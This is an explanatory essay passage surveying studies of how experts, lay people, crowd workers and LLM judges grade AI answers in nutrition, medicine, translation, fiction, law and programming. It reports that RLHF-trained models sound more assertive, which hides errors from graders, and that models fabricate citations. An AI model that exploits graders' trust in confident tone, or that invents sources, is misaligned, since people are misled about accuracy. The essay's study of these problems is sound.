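Developers often have language models, called LLM judges, grade other models' answers. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) compared one such judge, GPT-4, with experts and lay people. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists each judged pairs of answers to 25 questions in their field, and so did ten lay people per field. One answer in each pair came from GPT-4o and the other from the older GPT-3.5-turbo.

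The judge agreed with dietitians 64% of the time about which answer was better overall, and with psychologists 60% of the time. It agreed with lay people 80% of the time in both fields. Experts agreed with one another 75% of the time in dietetics and 72% in mental health, which is 11 and 12 percentage points more often than the judge agreed with them. When the researchers told the judge to act as an expert, its agreement with experts rose by four points and its agreement with lay people fell by four.

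All these percentages for the judge are multiples of four, which suggests that the researchers compared it with one collective verdict per question. If so, the gap between experts and lay people is four questions out of 25 in dietetics and five in mental health. So few questions could not produce the highly significant difference that the paper reports (p < 0.0001). The researchers presumably counted every rater's choice separately, but ten people who judge the same pair don't provide ten independent tests of the judge.

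The written explanations suggest one reason for the gap. The judge often equated clarity with detail, while experts wanted short, plain answers that a client could take in. One psychologist preferred a brief answer because too much information might worry a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Another called an answer harmful because it used a couple of vague symptoms to tell someone what condition they probably had. The judge tended to overlook problems like this.

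Szymanski and colleagues suspect that models tend to agree with lay people because developers train them mostly on lay people's preferences. They did not test this explanation, and others are possible. For example, GPT-4o is the stronger of the two models that wrote the answers, so lay people and the judge may both have favoured its answers because they were better.

*Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?*, a paper at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, also reports a gap between AI judges and experts. The researchers had a language model analyse 758 documents on machine learning, hand surgery and defence policy. The model produced one version of the analysis in a single step and a structured version by following a series of prompts to uncover hidden assumptions, look for what was absent and challenge its own conclusions. AI judges given no scoring criteria preferred the structured version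 96.2% of the time.

Four experts compared the analyses without knowing which was which. Two preferred the single-step version because it was more concrete and more disciplined about facts. One preferred the structured version for the depth of its inferences, and one saw no meaningful difference. The AI judges had scored the structured version highest for bringing assumptions to light, but the experts who preferred the single-step version thought these assumptions were obvious to anyone in the field. According to the paper, specialists already know most of what they leave unstated, so a model that spells it out looks insightful to an AI judge but tells an expert nothing new.

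Four people are too few to show what experts in three fields generally prefer. The explanation is plausible, but it implies that which analysis is better depends on the reader. A trainee surgeon might learn a lot from assumptions that seem obvious to a senior colleague. AI judges may also differ. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) reports that weaker judges become more likely to accept a wrong answer when they can see the reasoning behind it, while stronger judges are more selective.

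### Three doctors and seventy drug questions

We can't tell from evaluators' preferences whether they noticed the same faults. Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) asked about errors directly in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*. They used 70 questions that healthcare professionals, nearly all of them doctors, had sent to a drug information centre at Hannover Medical School in Germany in 2023. Three evaluators compared the centre's answers with ChatGPT 3.5's, without being told which was which, and noted whether each answer contained anything false.

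| Evaluator | Chatbot answers with errors | Physicians' answers with errors | Median language rating, chatbot (1–5) | Median language rating, physicians (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner (1 year of experience) | 32 of 70 (45.7%) | 4 of 70 (5.7%) | 4 | 5 |
| Advanced (4 years) | 23 of 70 (32.9%) | 5 of 70 (7.1%) | 5 | 5 |
| Expert (23 years) | 39 of 70 (55.7%) | 12 of 70 (17.1%) | 3 | 4 |

The study compares three colleagues, one at each level of expertise. All three are doctors who co-wrote the paper. Even the beginner knows far more about drugs than most people who use a chatbot, so the study provides no evidence about how lay people judge AI answers.

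The three evaluators often disagreed about which answers were wrong. Their Krippendorff's alpha for errors, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.486, below the paper's minimum of 0.667 for sufficient agreement. The expert flagged 39 of the chatbot's 70 answers and the advanced evaluator flagged 23, so they disagreed about at least 16.

Krichevsky and colleagues say that the detection rates reflected expertise, since the expert flagged the most errors. But the doctor with one year of experience flagged more chatbot answers than the doctor with four, and the study had no answer key to check the flags against. The expert may have known more or may have been stricter. Strictness probably played some part, because the expert also gave both the physicians and the chatbot lower marks for language than the other evaluators did. The evaluators' comments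 show that they sometimes counted missing information as an error, and some may have done so more than others.

Although the evaluators disagreed widely about the facts, they agreed almost completely about which answer was better (alpha = 0.943). The beginner preferred the physicians' answer in 69 of the 70 cases, the advanced evaluator in 68 and the expert in all 70. The chatbot's answers were typically more than twice as long, so the evaluators were not favouring longer answers. They may have relied on the source instead, since they recognised nearly every chatbot answer as AI-written.

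### Translation: professionals against crowd workers

Translation researchers had trouble with non-expert graders before chatbots became popular. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) describes a project in 11 languages in which crowd workers, people hired online for small tasks, gave machine translations higher marks than professional translators did. The crowd workers also made very few corrections when asked to edit the translations.

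Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, made a cleaner comparison by having both groups use the same 0-to-6 scale. They took translations from the 2020 round of WMT, a yearly contest for translation systems, and included some by humans. For English to German, 276 crowd workers and six professionals rated ten sets of translations of the same news texts. All the raters were native German speakers, so the crowd workers could judge whether the German sounded natural.

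| Translation into German | Crowd workers' average | Professionals' average |
|---|---|---|
| First human translation | 5.31 | 5.16 |
| Second human translation | 5.20 | 4.90 |
| Human paraphrase | 5.04 | 4.32 |
| Best-rated machine translation | 5.11 | 3.95 |
| Worst-rated machine translation | 4.85 | 3.32 |

The crowd workers' average scores differ by less than half a point from best to worst, while the professionals' differ by almost two points. For Chinese to English, the 70 crowd workers ranked a machine translation first and one of the two human translations seventh out of ten. The professionals ranked both human translations at the top.

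The crowd workers misjudged the paraphrase, which linguists had produced by rewording an existing translation as much as they could while keeping the meaning. Professionals saw that it was still correct and ranked it above every machine translation, but the crowd workers ranked it below the best machine translation. Freitag and colleagues infer that crowd workers favour literal translations, which are easier to rate. Someone who looks for each English word in the German text is trying to check accuracy, not simply responding to surface features, but the method fails when a good translator has changed the structure of the sentence.

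Another group of professionals marked every error in the translations, a method known as Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). In the researchers' version, the score for a passage is roughly:

penalty = 5 × number of major errors + 1 × number of minor errors

Each minor punctuation error carries a penalty of 0.1, and a passage too garbled to analyse gets 25. For translations into German, the average penalty was 0.75 for the best human translation and 2.02 for the best machine translation. Most major errors were errors of accuracy. The rankings were close to those from the professionals' simple ratings, so the choice of raters affected the ranking of systems more than the choice between the two methods. For individual passages, the two methods agreed only moderately.

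Translation systems have improved a lot since 2020, so the scores are out of date, but the contest has changed its methods. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes MQM and a simpler method, Error Span Annotation (ESA), as the de facto gold standards at WMT. In ESA, raters mark errors without sorting them into categories, then give an overall score from 0 to 100. According to *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025), professional translators provide the MQM ratings and expert raters provide the ESA ratings.

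These raters still miss errors that others find. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov and colleagues, 2025), highly skilled translators marked 90% of the errors that WMT's assessors had marked, but the assessors had marked only 21% of the errors that the translators did. The two groups used different procedures, so skill may explain only part of the gap.

### Fiction: experts notice wording that other readers accept

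Much of a fiction expert's knowledge is about wording. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers from leading US creative-writing programmes and 516 college-educated general readers. Both groups compared pairs of excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of a well-known author. In each pair, one of the 28 writers had written one excerpt and an AI model the other. Participants didn't know which was which, and nobody judged their own work.

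In the first round, the models worked from instructions and 20 sample passages. In the second, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 authors. The table shows how often readers chose the AI excerpt, with first-round figures converted from the paper's odds ratios.

| Question | AI version | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which is better written? | Instructions and samples | 27% | 57% |
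| Which is better written? | Fine-tuned | 58% | 70% |
| Which is closer to the author's style? | Instructions and samples | 29% | 51% |
| Which is closer to the author's style? | Fine-tuned | 74% | 80% |

Trained writers and general readers had opposite preferences about writing quality in the first round. In the second round, both preferred the AI, general readers by a wider margin. Features that make text recognisable as AI-written partly explain these preferences. Detection software identified 97% of the first round's AI excerpts but only 3% of the second round's fine-tuned ones. In the first round, the more strongly the software identified an excerpt as AI-written, the less likely trained writers were to choose it, and clichés accounted for about 16% of this effect. General readers didn't mark such excerpts down.

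Consumers judging health websites talked about design and experts rarely did, but here the experts were the ones who reacted to presentation, because they had learned to recognise clichés. Expertise in writing therefore helps people check style more finely, as well as check content.

The trained readers were the same 28 people who had written the human excerpts, so they may have favoured work that reflected their own training. They agreed with one another moderately well about quality in the first round (a kappa of 0.41, on a scale similar to alpha), whereas general readers hardly agreed (0.08). General readers still favoured the AI on average, so their choices were not just random, but one general reader's choice is a poor predictor of another's.

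### Law: how much of a preference does style explain?

Experts may also be swayed by style in ways they would not defend. Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*. Sixteen contract law professors from 14 US law schools wrote short answers to questions students might ask after class. They then judged 2,918 pairs of unlabelled answers and chose the one in each pair they would rather give a student. Answers from two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, beat the professors' answers about 75% of the time. The study included no students or other lay people, so it doesn't show whether they would have chosen differently.

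The researchers measured seven surface features of each answer that a computer can count, including length, legal references, confident tone and readability. They used regression to predict the winner of each pair from the differences in these features. Longer answers won more often. Answers that a standard formula rated easier to read won less often, as did those with more teaching devices, such as questions to the student.

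The AI answers won more often than these features predicted, and the gap was largest where the predicted chance of winning was lowest. Salinas and colleagues take this as a sign that the professors were responding at least partly to content. That is reasonable, but the evidence is indirect. The seven features are crude measures of style, so the unexplained part of the preference could also reflect aspects of style they miss, such as smooth transitions between sentences. Length is ambiguous too, because longer answers may have covered more of the law.

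The professors' other judgments support the researchers' interpretation. On average, they flagged 12.06% of their colleagues' answers as likely to harm a student's learning, but only 3.53% of the AI's. The researchers also checked whether better instructors, as measured by the success of their own answers, were better at recognising a good human answer. They found no clear trend, but this is a weak test of whether expertise matters because there were only sixteen judges and all of them teach the subject.

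The professors preferred AI answers, while the doctors in Hannover almost always preferred human ones, but the two comparisons were very different. The professors aimed to write each answer in three minutes or less, without research. The Hannover centre typically spent 30 minutes to two hours on an answer, and its answers were compared with those of a much older model.

### When a lay preference is the right measure

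None of these studies repeated the key step of the car experiment, which was to vary only the accuracy of the text. They show that experts and lay people often want different things from AI output, but not how much lay graders respond to accuracy when presentation stays the same. The pattern from web articles holds best where graders need their own knowledge or skill, such as knowing a limit on added sugar or recognising a free but faithful translation. It doesn't hold in fiction, and it is weaker in fields where experts have to explain things to clients or students, because presentation is part of their job.

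For some questions, lay people are the better judges. A dietitian who wants answers to avoid the term "glycemic index" is guessing what clients will understand, but a client can say whether the term is confusing. Lay users in the nutrition study also wanted food suggestions that fit their budget, which they know better than a dietitian does. A publisher who wants to know whether people will enjoy a story should ask many likely readers, because their tastes differ.

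A lay reader's opinion that an answer is clear is no evidence that it is correct, and the reader may not have understood it. The twin-turbo reply is easy to follow, but it gives the order of the turbos backwards. Evaluators could test clarity more reliably by asking lay readers to explain the answer in their own words, and have an expert check whether it is correct. A single overall preference combines these two judgments, so a reward model's training data doesn't record whether the grader chose the clearer answer or the more accurate one.

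## Which errors do non-experts miss?

A grader may approve an answer with a mistake in it for one of three reasons. Suppose three people each give the twin-turbo reply four stars out of five, although it has the turbos in the wrong order. The first read only the opening and the recommendation, so they overlooked the error. The second read the incorrect sentence carefully but didn't recognise the error because they didn't know which turbo should come first. The third knew the right order and noticed the mistake, but discounted it because the reply was otherwise clear and helpful.

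Graders can give a flawed answer the same rating because they overlook an error, can't recognise it, or notice it but give it little weight. Each case needs a different remedy. People who overlook errors need encouragement to look for them, such as more time, better pay or an instruction to check every claim. People who can't recognise an error need knowledge, either from an expert or from evidence they can follow. When people give errors little weight, researchers can change the question, for instance by asking about accuracy separately. Giving an error little weight is sometimes reasonable, since a small slip may not matter to the person who asked.

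As in Fogg's product of prominence and interpretation, the steps multiply:

chance that an error lowers the rating = chance of looking × chance of recognising it × chance of giving it weight

A grader who looks at half the claims, recognises a tenth of the errors in them and always marks those errors down will catch 5% of all errors. With enough time to look at every claim, the same grader would catch only 10%.

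### Errors that a careful reader could have found

Missed errors are easiest to demonstrate when finding them takes no special knowledge. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers check 1,500 AI answers for errors. The models had summarised news articles, written product descriptions from a specification, or explained how to do everyday things such as making sloe gin, with hidden instructions to vary the style of their answers. The crowdworkers were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The three researchers then carefully checked a sample of 300 answers themselves.

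| Style of answer | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers | Changed information, crowdworkers | Changed information, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

"Changed information" means that an answer misrepresents something in the user's request, such as a summary that alters a fact from the article. The crowdworkers only had to compare two texts to find these errors, but in ordinary answers they reported them a third as often as the researchers did. They reported factual errors about a fifth as often. The researchers were computer scientists with no special knowledge of gin or consumer goods, so they probably found more errors because they checked more carefully,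 more than because of their expertise.

The crowdworkers had little time to be careful. They earned 60 pence for each pair of answers they checked, and median pay across the experiments was over £13 an hour, which works out to less than three minutes per pair. In that time they had to read the request and both answers, check for seven kinds of error, and do any searches.

The way the researchers combined verdicts may also have hidden some cases where evaluators noticed an error. In an earlier round, the researchers took the majority of four verdicts on each answer, counting a tie as half, and they describe this round's procedure as similar. If each of four people independently has a one-in-five chance of noticing an error, the chance that at least one notices it is 59%, but the chance that three or more do is under 3%. A majority vote therefore discards most errors that only a minority of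 evaluators can see.

### How an assertive tone hides errors

The crowdworkers reported factual errors in 2.2% of assertive answers, about half the rate for ordinary ones, although the researchers found more errors in the assertive answers. In cautious answers, the crowdworkers reported more errors than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. The researchers' percentages are rough because they checked at most about 60 answers in each style. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, so tone was not the only difference. But fewer claims would not lead people to report more errors, so the crowdworkers were probably reacting to how sure the answers sounded.

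Crowdworkers may have reported some errors without actually finding them. In the earlier round, Hosking and colleagues included answers that belonged to a different request. This mismatch doesn't affect whether an answer is true, but crowdworkers still marked these answers as less factual. Their low opinion of the whole answer seems to have affected how they judged its details. A hesitant tone could have the same effect, so crowdworkers may have done better on cautious answers partly because the tone made them suspicious.

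This matters for training because crowdworkers also gave more assertive answers higher overall scores (a correlation of 0.68). Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, a model trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than another company's model at the same level of rated quality. They call this evidence preliminary because the two models differed in other ways.

All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, so their error rates are out of date, but tone may still affect how much people trust an answer. Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that people trust an AI answer more when it expresses certainty, and also when it is longer, even if the longer answer is less accurate. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) cites this result to help explain its findings about its own evaluators.

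### When time and a search engine don't help

People who take their time can still lack the knowledge to spot an error. GPQA, a 2023 test by David Rein and colleagues, measured how far web search can make up for that lack of knowledge. Specialists wrote its 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry so that a search would not reveal the answers. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), highly skilled non-experts scored 34%, although they spent more than 30 minutes on average and could use the web freely. People who had or were working towards a PhD in the field scored 65%.

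Each question has four options, so guessing would give 25%. A standard correction estimates how much of a score reflects knowledge:

share known = (score − 0.25) ÷ (1 − 0.25)

This gives 12% for the non-experts and 53% for the experts, so even after half an hour of searching, the non-experts did only slightly better than guessing. However, the test deliberately used questions that are hard to answer by searching, and many errors in AI answers are much easier to look up. Choosing among four options also differs from noticing a false sentence in a paragraph, where the reader isn't told which sentence to doubt.

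The best AI models now score above 95% on GPQA Diamond, the test's 198 hardest questions, up from GPT-4's 39% when GPQA came out. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) lists a top score of 95.45% as of September 2026, and the company no longer runs the test on new models because scores have levelled off near the maximum. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists a top score of 96.3%, for GPT-6 Astra. These scores aren't directly comparable with the human ones above, which cover all 448 questions, because the Diamond set includes only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

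Non-experts are in a weak position to check a model this good. Suppose the model answers 96% of the Diamond questions correctly and the person checking it gets more than half wrong, as most of the non-experts did. If that person rejected every answer that differed from their own, they would reject more than ten right answers for each wrong one.

### Programmers who could test the answers

Programmers have an advantage over most evaluators because they can run an answer's code to see whether it works. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) studied how well programmers use this advantage. They took 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help each other, and put them to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. The researchers found incorrect information in 52% of the answers.

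Twelve programmers then judged answers to some of these questions. Eleven were students and one worked in industry, and eight rated themselves as proficient. For each question, they saw one answer by ChatGPT and one by a human, without labels. They could search the web, read documentation and test code, but couldn't look at Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. They still failed to identify wrong answers 39% of the time.

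Seven of the twelve said that the thorough, easy-to-read explanations had made them believe wrong answers, and six blamed their own lack of expertise. Kabir and colleagues found no significant relation between familiarity with the topic and missed errors, but with so few people, the study could easily have failed to detect one. Participants had 20 minutes for about five questions, or roughly two minutes per answer, so they may have missed some errors because they didn't have time to test the code.

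The programmers did better overall than you would expect from the 39%. They rated the correctness of human answers 4.41 on average on a five-point scale, and ChatGPT's 3.21, so they clearly noticed many of the faults. Most of them were near-experts with tools for checking, so we can't infer much from this result about how someone who can't program would do.

### Do people care about the errors they notice?

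It is harder to show that people notice an error but disregard it. In their earlier round of 900 answers, Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowdworkers mark ten kinds of error and another give each answer an overall score from 1 to 5. They then used regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most, while factual errors and changed information lowered it far less.

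The people who gave the scores may never have noticed the errors, which other people had marked, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that people care little about accuracy. The crowdworkers also agreed less about factual errors (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (0.94), and regression tends to underestimate the weight of anything measured unreliably. Whatever the reason, the experiment shows that an overall score is a poor guide to factual accuracy.

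People who had marked errors themselves gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely than other people's scores did. Hosking and colleagues conclude that looking for specific errors affects how people judge overall quality. If so, asking about errors first would be an easy way to give them more weight in overall scores. Part of the effect may be an artefact, because one person's error marks and overall score tend to agree more than those of two different people.

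In a study by Kabir and colleagues, programmers preferred ChatGPT's answer about 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. But five of the study's eight ChatGPT answers were wrong, so picking among them at random would have produced a wrong one about 63% of the time. The 77% figure is based on only about 20 choices, so the difference could easily be chance. Ten of the twelve participants named correctness as the main reason for their preferences, but these choices show no sign of that. The clearest evidence of discounting would be participants preferring an answer they had rated incorrect, but the published totals don't show how often that happened.

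### What untrained evaluators use instead

Evaluators who can't judge the content, or don't look closely at it, have to rely on something else. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked 780 untrained people to guess whether a human or a model had written each of five short texts. Those who saw texts by GPT-3, a model from 2020, guessed right 49.9% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. The researchers then labeled the reasons given in 150 of the responses. Of these labels, 47% concerned form, such as spelling or style, and 25% concerned content. Participants also drew opposite conclusions from the same features, with some taking spelling mistakes as a sign of a human and others as a sign of a machine.

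This task differs from grading because people in the study were trying to identify the author, not find errors. Form is a sensible place to look for signs of authorship, but untrained people learned little from it when both texts were fluent. Brief training raised their accuracy to 55% at best.

Oliveira and colleagues studied something closer to ordinary grading, with newer models. In 2025, three communication researchers evaluated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat in three rounds, and two analysts reviewed their verdicts. The evaluators tended to treat long answers and many references as signs of quality, and rarely complained about irrelevant material. They also confused the criteria on the form, for instance by criticising an answer's depth under "correctness". Oliveira and colleagues report that the evaluators relied on a few general impressions instead of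 checking each criterion separately.

The evaluators were academics who knew the study was about errors in AI answers, so ignorance of the problem doesn't explain what they missed. But there were only three of them, and the paper mostly gives examples instead of counts. No subject experts set a standard, so the analysts used their own judgment to decide what counted as an error.

### Lay trust in doubtful medical answers

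Misplaced trust could do the most harm in medicine. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 also answer 150 questions that patients had asked doctors online. Four physicians rated the accuracy of the AI answers. The researchers then showed lay participants a mix of doctors' answers, high-accuracy AI answers and low-accuracy AI answers, 30 of each. NEJM AI published the study in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*.

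In the experiment that tested trust most directly, 96 people each judged ten answers without knowing who had written them.

| Answer | Called valid | Trust (1–5) | Would follow the advice (1–5) | Understood the answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 | 4.58 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 | 4.48 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 | 3.97 |

Participants accepted nearly nine in ten of the low-accuracy answers and said they would follow the advice in them almost as readily as the advice in the accurate ones. They found the doctors' answers hardest to understand, which may explain why those answers scored lowest.

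The participants could, however, tell accurate AI answers from inaccurate ones to some extent. Their d′, the measure used earlier for the car experiment, was about 0.5 (1.64 − 1.13), close to the car experts' 0.55 and well above the novices' −0.09. This estimate is uncertain because it rests on 30 answers of each kind, and the two kinds may have differed in ways other than accuracy. It suggests that people went wrong mainly because they were too ready to accept any answer, not because they couldn't tell good answers from bad at all.

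The "low accuracy" label also included answers that most physicians had rated "maybe" and none had called inaccurate, so a participant who accepted one did not necessarily miss an error. Some of the "inaccurate" answers may also have been acceptable, because the physicians knew that an AI had written them, and Shekar and colleagues later found that doctors gave AI answers lower ratings when they knew this. GPT-3 is several generations old, so the study can't show how many bad medical answers people accept from current models.

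### What it takes to see each kind of error

Most of these studies counted errors without sorting them, but the knowledge an evaluator needs to catch an error varies greatly with the kind of error. The twin-turbo reply can illustrate five kinds, though it needs small changes to show the first and last.

| Kind of error | Example | What an evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| False specific | The turbos are in the right order, but the handover comes at 7,500 revolutions per minute, faster than most car engines run | The right figure, or a reliable place to find it |
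| Omission | The reply doesn't mention that many twin-turbo engines have two equal turbos working side by side | An idea of what a full answer would contain |
| Wrong relation | The large turbo comes before the small one | An understanding of how the parts work together |
| Unsupported citation | The report compared turbocharged engines with engines that have no turbo | The report, and time to read it |
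| Advice that is wrong for the case | The reply recommends a twin-turbo to someone who makes only short trips in town and wants cheap repairs | The person's circumstances, and knowledge of which ones matter |

False specifics are often easy to look up, so many of them probably go unnoticed because nobody checks. The correct sentences around them make a check seem unnecessary, as they may have done for the experts in the car experiment. Hosking and colleagues' figures for factual errors combine false specifics with every other kind of false statement. Kabir and colleagues found factual errors, such as links that didn't exist, in 36% of the wrong programming answers, but they don't report how many of these errors the programmers missed.

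Wrong relations are harder to catch by searching, because the terms are all correct and only the connection between them is false. Someone who searches for "twin turbo", "large" and "small" will find plenty of pages that contain all the words. Oliveira and colleagues suspect their evaluators matched keywords this way and took correct names as a sign of correct facts. The best evidence is the car experiment, which reversed facts but kept the vocabulary and found no measurable effect on novices' trust.

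Medical answers can go wrong in the same way. A patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin, and GPT-3 replied that it might. The doctor said no, because the air usually comes from a collapsed lung, which needs a drain. A lay reader can't spot this error without knowing the usual cause. Shekar and colleagues don't report how participants judged this answer.

Omissions are hard to notice because they leave nothing on the page to check. None of the studies described here planted omissions and measured who noticed them, but Kabir and colleagues' results hint that programmers miss some. The researchers judged 35% of ChatGPT's answers incomplete, while the programmers rated its answers as comprehensive as the human ones (3.98 against 3.89). The programmers saw only eight questions, though, so their sample may have contained few incomplete answers. People can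 notice gaps in subjects they know. When a chatbot named one public health problem at the 2024 Olympics, one of Oliveira and colleagues' evaluators objected that there had been several, although the question had asked for only one.

Evaluators need the least domain expertise to catch an unsupported citation, since they can often compare the claim with the source. The crowdworkers who missed changed information in summaries had an even easier version of this task, because they already had the article. Oliveira and colleagues asked the chatbots about an AI summit in Brussels that never took place. Gemini described its outcomes and cited credible sources that covered the summit's supposed topics but not the event. The evaluators gave other answers good marks for credibility despite weak or inaccessible references. These are single examples, and the paper doesn't measure how often evaluators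 missed a bad citation.

Advice can be wrong for a person's situation even when each fact in it is correct. In Oliveira and colleagues' study, someone planning a trip to Japan wanted to see the cherry blossom but could travel only in mid-May. Le Chat recommended three blossom festivals, then mentioned at the end that the blossom would mostly be over. The researchers cite this as an example of misplaced information, which evaluators rarely reported, although they could have spotted this case by comparing the dates. Such errors were common in programming, where 54% of the wrong answers came from misunderstanding the question, but nobody counted how many of these errors the participants missed.

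Shekar and colleagues' participants were imagining themselves as the patient, so they had no case of their own to compare with the advice. Real patients know more about their circumstances but may not know which details matter. Someone who takes a blood thinner may see nothing wrong with general advice to take ibuprofen for a headache, and a pharmacist who hasn't been told about the blood thinner won't see the danger either.

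## What do experts miss, and how narrow is their expertise?

Most of the car experts described earlier trusted an article that was wrong about its subject, but some of them were only hobbyists. A fairer test would use people who know the material as well as anyone can. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) came close to this by asking scientists to judge AI answers about papers those scientists had written.

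### Scientists judge answers about their own papers

The researchers built a system that searched a set of papers for relevant passages and had a language model write an answer from them. The model, Mixtral 8x7B, is small enough to run on a laboratory's own computers but well behind current models. Two scientists asked 68 questions about their own papers and commented on the answers. From these comments the team developed a schema of 20 error patterns in seven categories.

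Ten more scientists then tried out the schema. They had 10 to 45 years of research experience, mostly in engineering, and each wrote twelve questions about three of their own papers. In the first part of a two-hour session, they read the answers for the first time and pointed out any faults they saw. In the second part, they worked through 34 questions, based on the schema, about particular kinds of fault.

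| Category | What goes wrong | Patterns that the ten scientists reported most often without the schema |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect answer | The answer contradicts the paper or itself | Misreads the paper (10 of 10) |
| Hallucination | The model makes up terms, figures or citations | Invents technical content, or facts from outside the paper (3 each) |
| Incomplete answer | The answer leaves out details, sections or whole papers | Misses the main point, or lacks detail (8 each) |
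| Question interpretation | The answer addresses something else | Misunderstands the question (8) |
| Synthesis | The answer fails to connect several papers | Treats each paper in isolation (8) |
| Formatting | The answer is wordy or uses the wrong notation | Too wordy (8) |
| System failure | The model or the search component can't handle the material | Limits of the model, such as not reading figures (4) |

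The scientists were good at finding errors of correctness and completeness without being prompted, including some errors that would be hard to catch by looking up terms. When one of them asked what a diffractive optic is, the system replied that it changes light through processes such as reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion. All four are real optical processes, but the answer left out diffraction, which is how a diffractive optic works. When the same scientist asked how such optics are made, the system instead gave a mostly true account of their properties and uses.

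The scientists were much worse at finding made-up citations. Only one of the ten set out to check whether the citations were correct, though others noticed mistakes by accident, such as an error in their own name. A librarian could do this check without knowing optics or acoustics. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suspect that the scientists didn't know how often models fabricate citations and had little time to look them up. Those who didn't check were much like the students who valued references without reading them.

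The schema helped most with this kind of error. According to the paper's results table, eight scientists reported fabricated citation details when they had the schema's questions in front of them, though the paper's text names only five. Two also found references to pages, tables or figures that didn't exist. The scientists always used the schema in the second part of the session, so a second reading may have turned up some of these errors. But a second reading should have helped with every kind of error, and nobody reported a new misreading of a paper, so the schema's questions are the likelier explanation. The questions also tired the scientists out, which limits how often anyone would use all 34.

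Nobody counted how many errors the answers contained, so we don't know what share the scientists missed. The study also had no group of non-experts. The closest comparison is with a single model developer, in an example about a trial run of microphones. According to the system's answer, the trial had gone well, with faults in only 8 of 185 microphones. A scientist called this accurate but incomplete, because it left out an earlier test in which the team had learned most of its lessons. The scientist labelled the error as incomplete and chronological, while the developer labelled it "lacks detail" and "crucial information missing".

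Martin-Boyle and colleagues conclude that the developer missed the chronological error, but their example shows only that the scientist described it more precisely. The developer did record that something important was missing and, according to the paper's account of its method, was labelling the scientist's written comments. None of the ten later scientists reported a gap in the order of events unprompted, and only one did with the schema. Their answers may have contained few such gaps, or they may be hard to notice even for the people who did the research.

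### Expert in the field or in the question?

Most graders don't get to judge answers about their own work. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, compared near-experts, who know the broad field, with deep experts, who know the exact question. They used long AI-written reports that answer research questions in computer science, and an LLM judge that scores each report on four metrics:

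- Answer recall is the share of the necessary points that the report covers.
- Answer relevance is the share of its paragraphs that address the question.
- Citation precision is the share of its citations that support the claims they accompany.
- Citation recall is the share of its claims that their citations fully support.

The researchers hired five freelancers with advanced degrees. Four of them served as near-experts, rating reports on questions they had picked as within or near their field. All five served as deep experts, rating reports on questions they had written themselves, ideally from their own research. For each metric, the table shows how often the experts and the LLM judge agreed on which of two reports was better, or that the two were tied. It also gives the correlation between their rankings.

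| Metric | Agreement, near-experts | Agreement, deep experts | Correlation, near-experts | Correlation, deep experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer recall | 58.3% | 60.0% | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Answer relevance | 43.3% | 54.7% | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Citation precision | 50.0% | 50.7% | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Citation recall | 63.3% | 53.3% | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| Average of the four | 66.7% | 58.7% | 0.42 | 0.33 |

Deep experts agreed with the judge more often than near-experts did about relevance, and less often about whether citations fully supported the claims. The correlation was lower for deep experts on every metric. The two measures can move in opposite directions because they treat ties differently. The correlation here is Kendall's tau-b:

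τ-b = (C − D) ÷ √(E × J)

C is the number of pairs that the expert and the judge put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. E is the number of pairs in which the expert picked a winner, and J is the same for the judge. A pair that both call a tie counts as agreement but adds nothing to C. Agreement can therefore rise while the correlation falls, as it did for answer recall, if more of the matches are shared ties.

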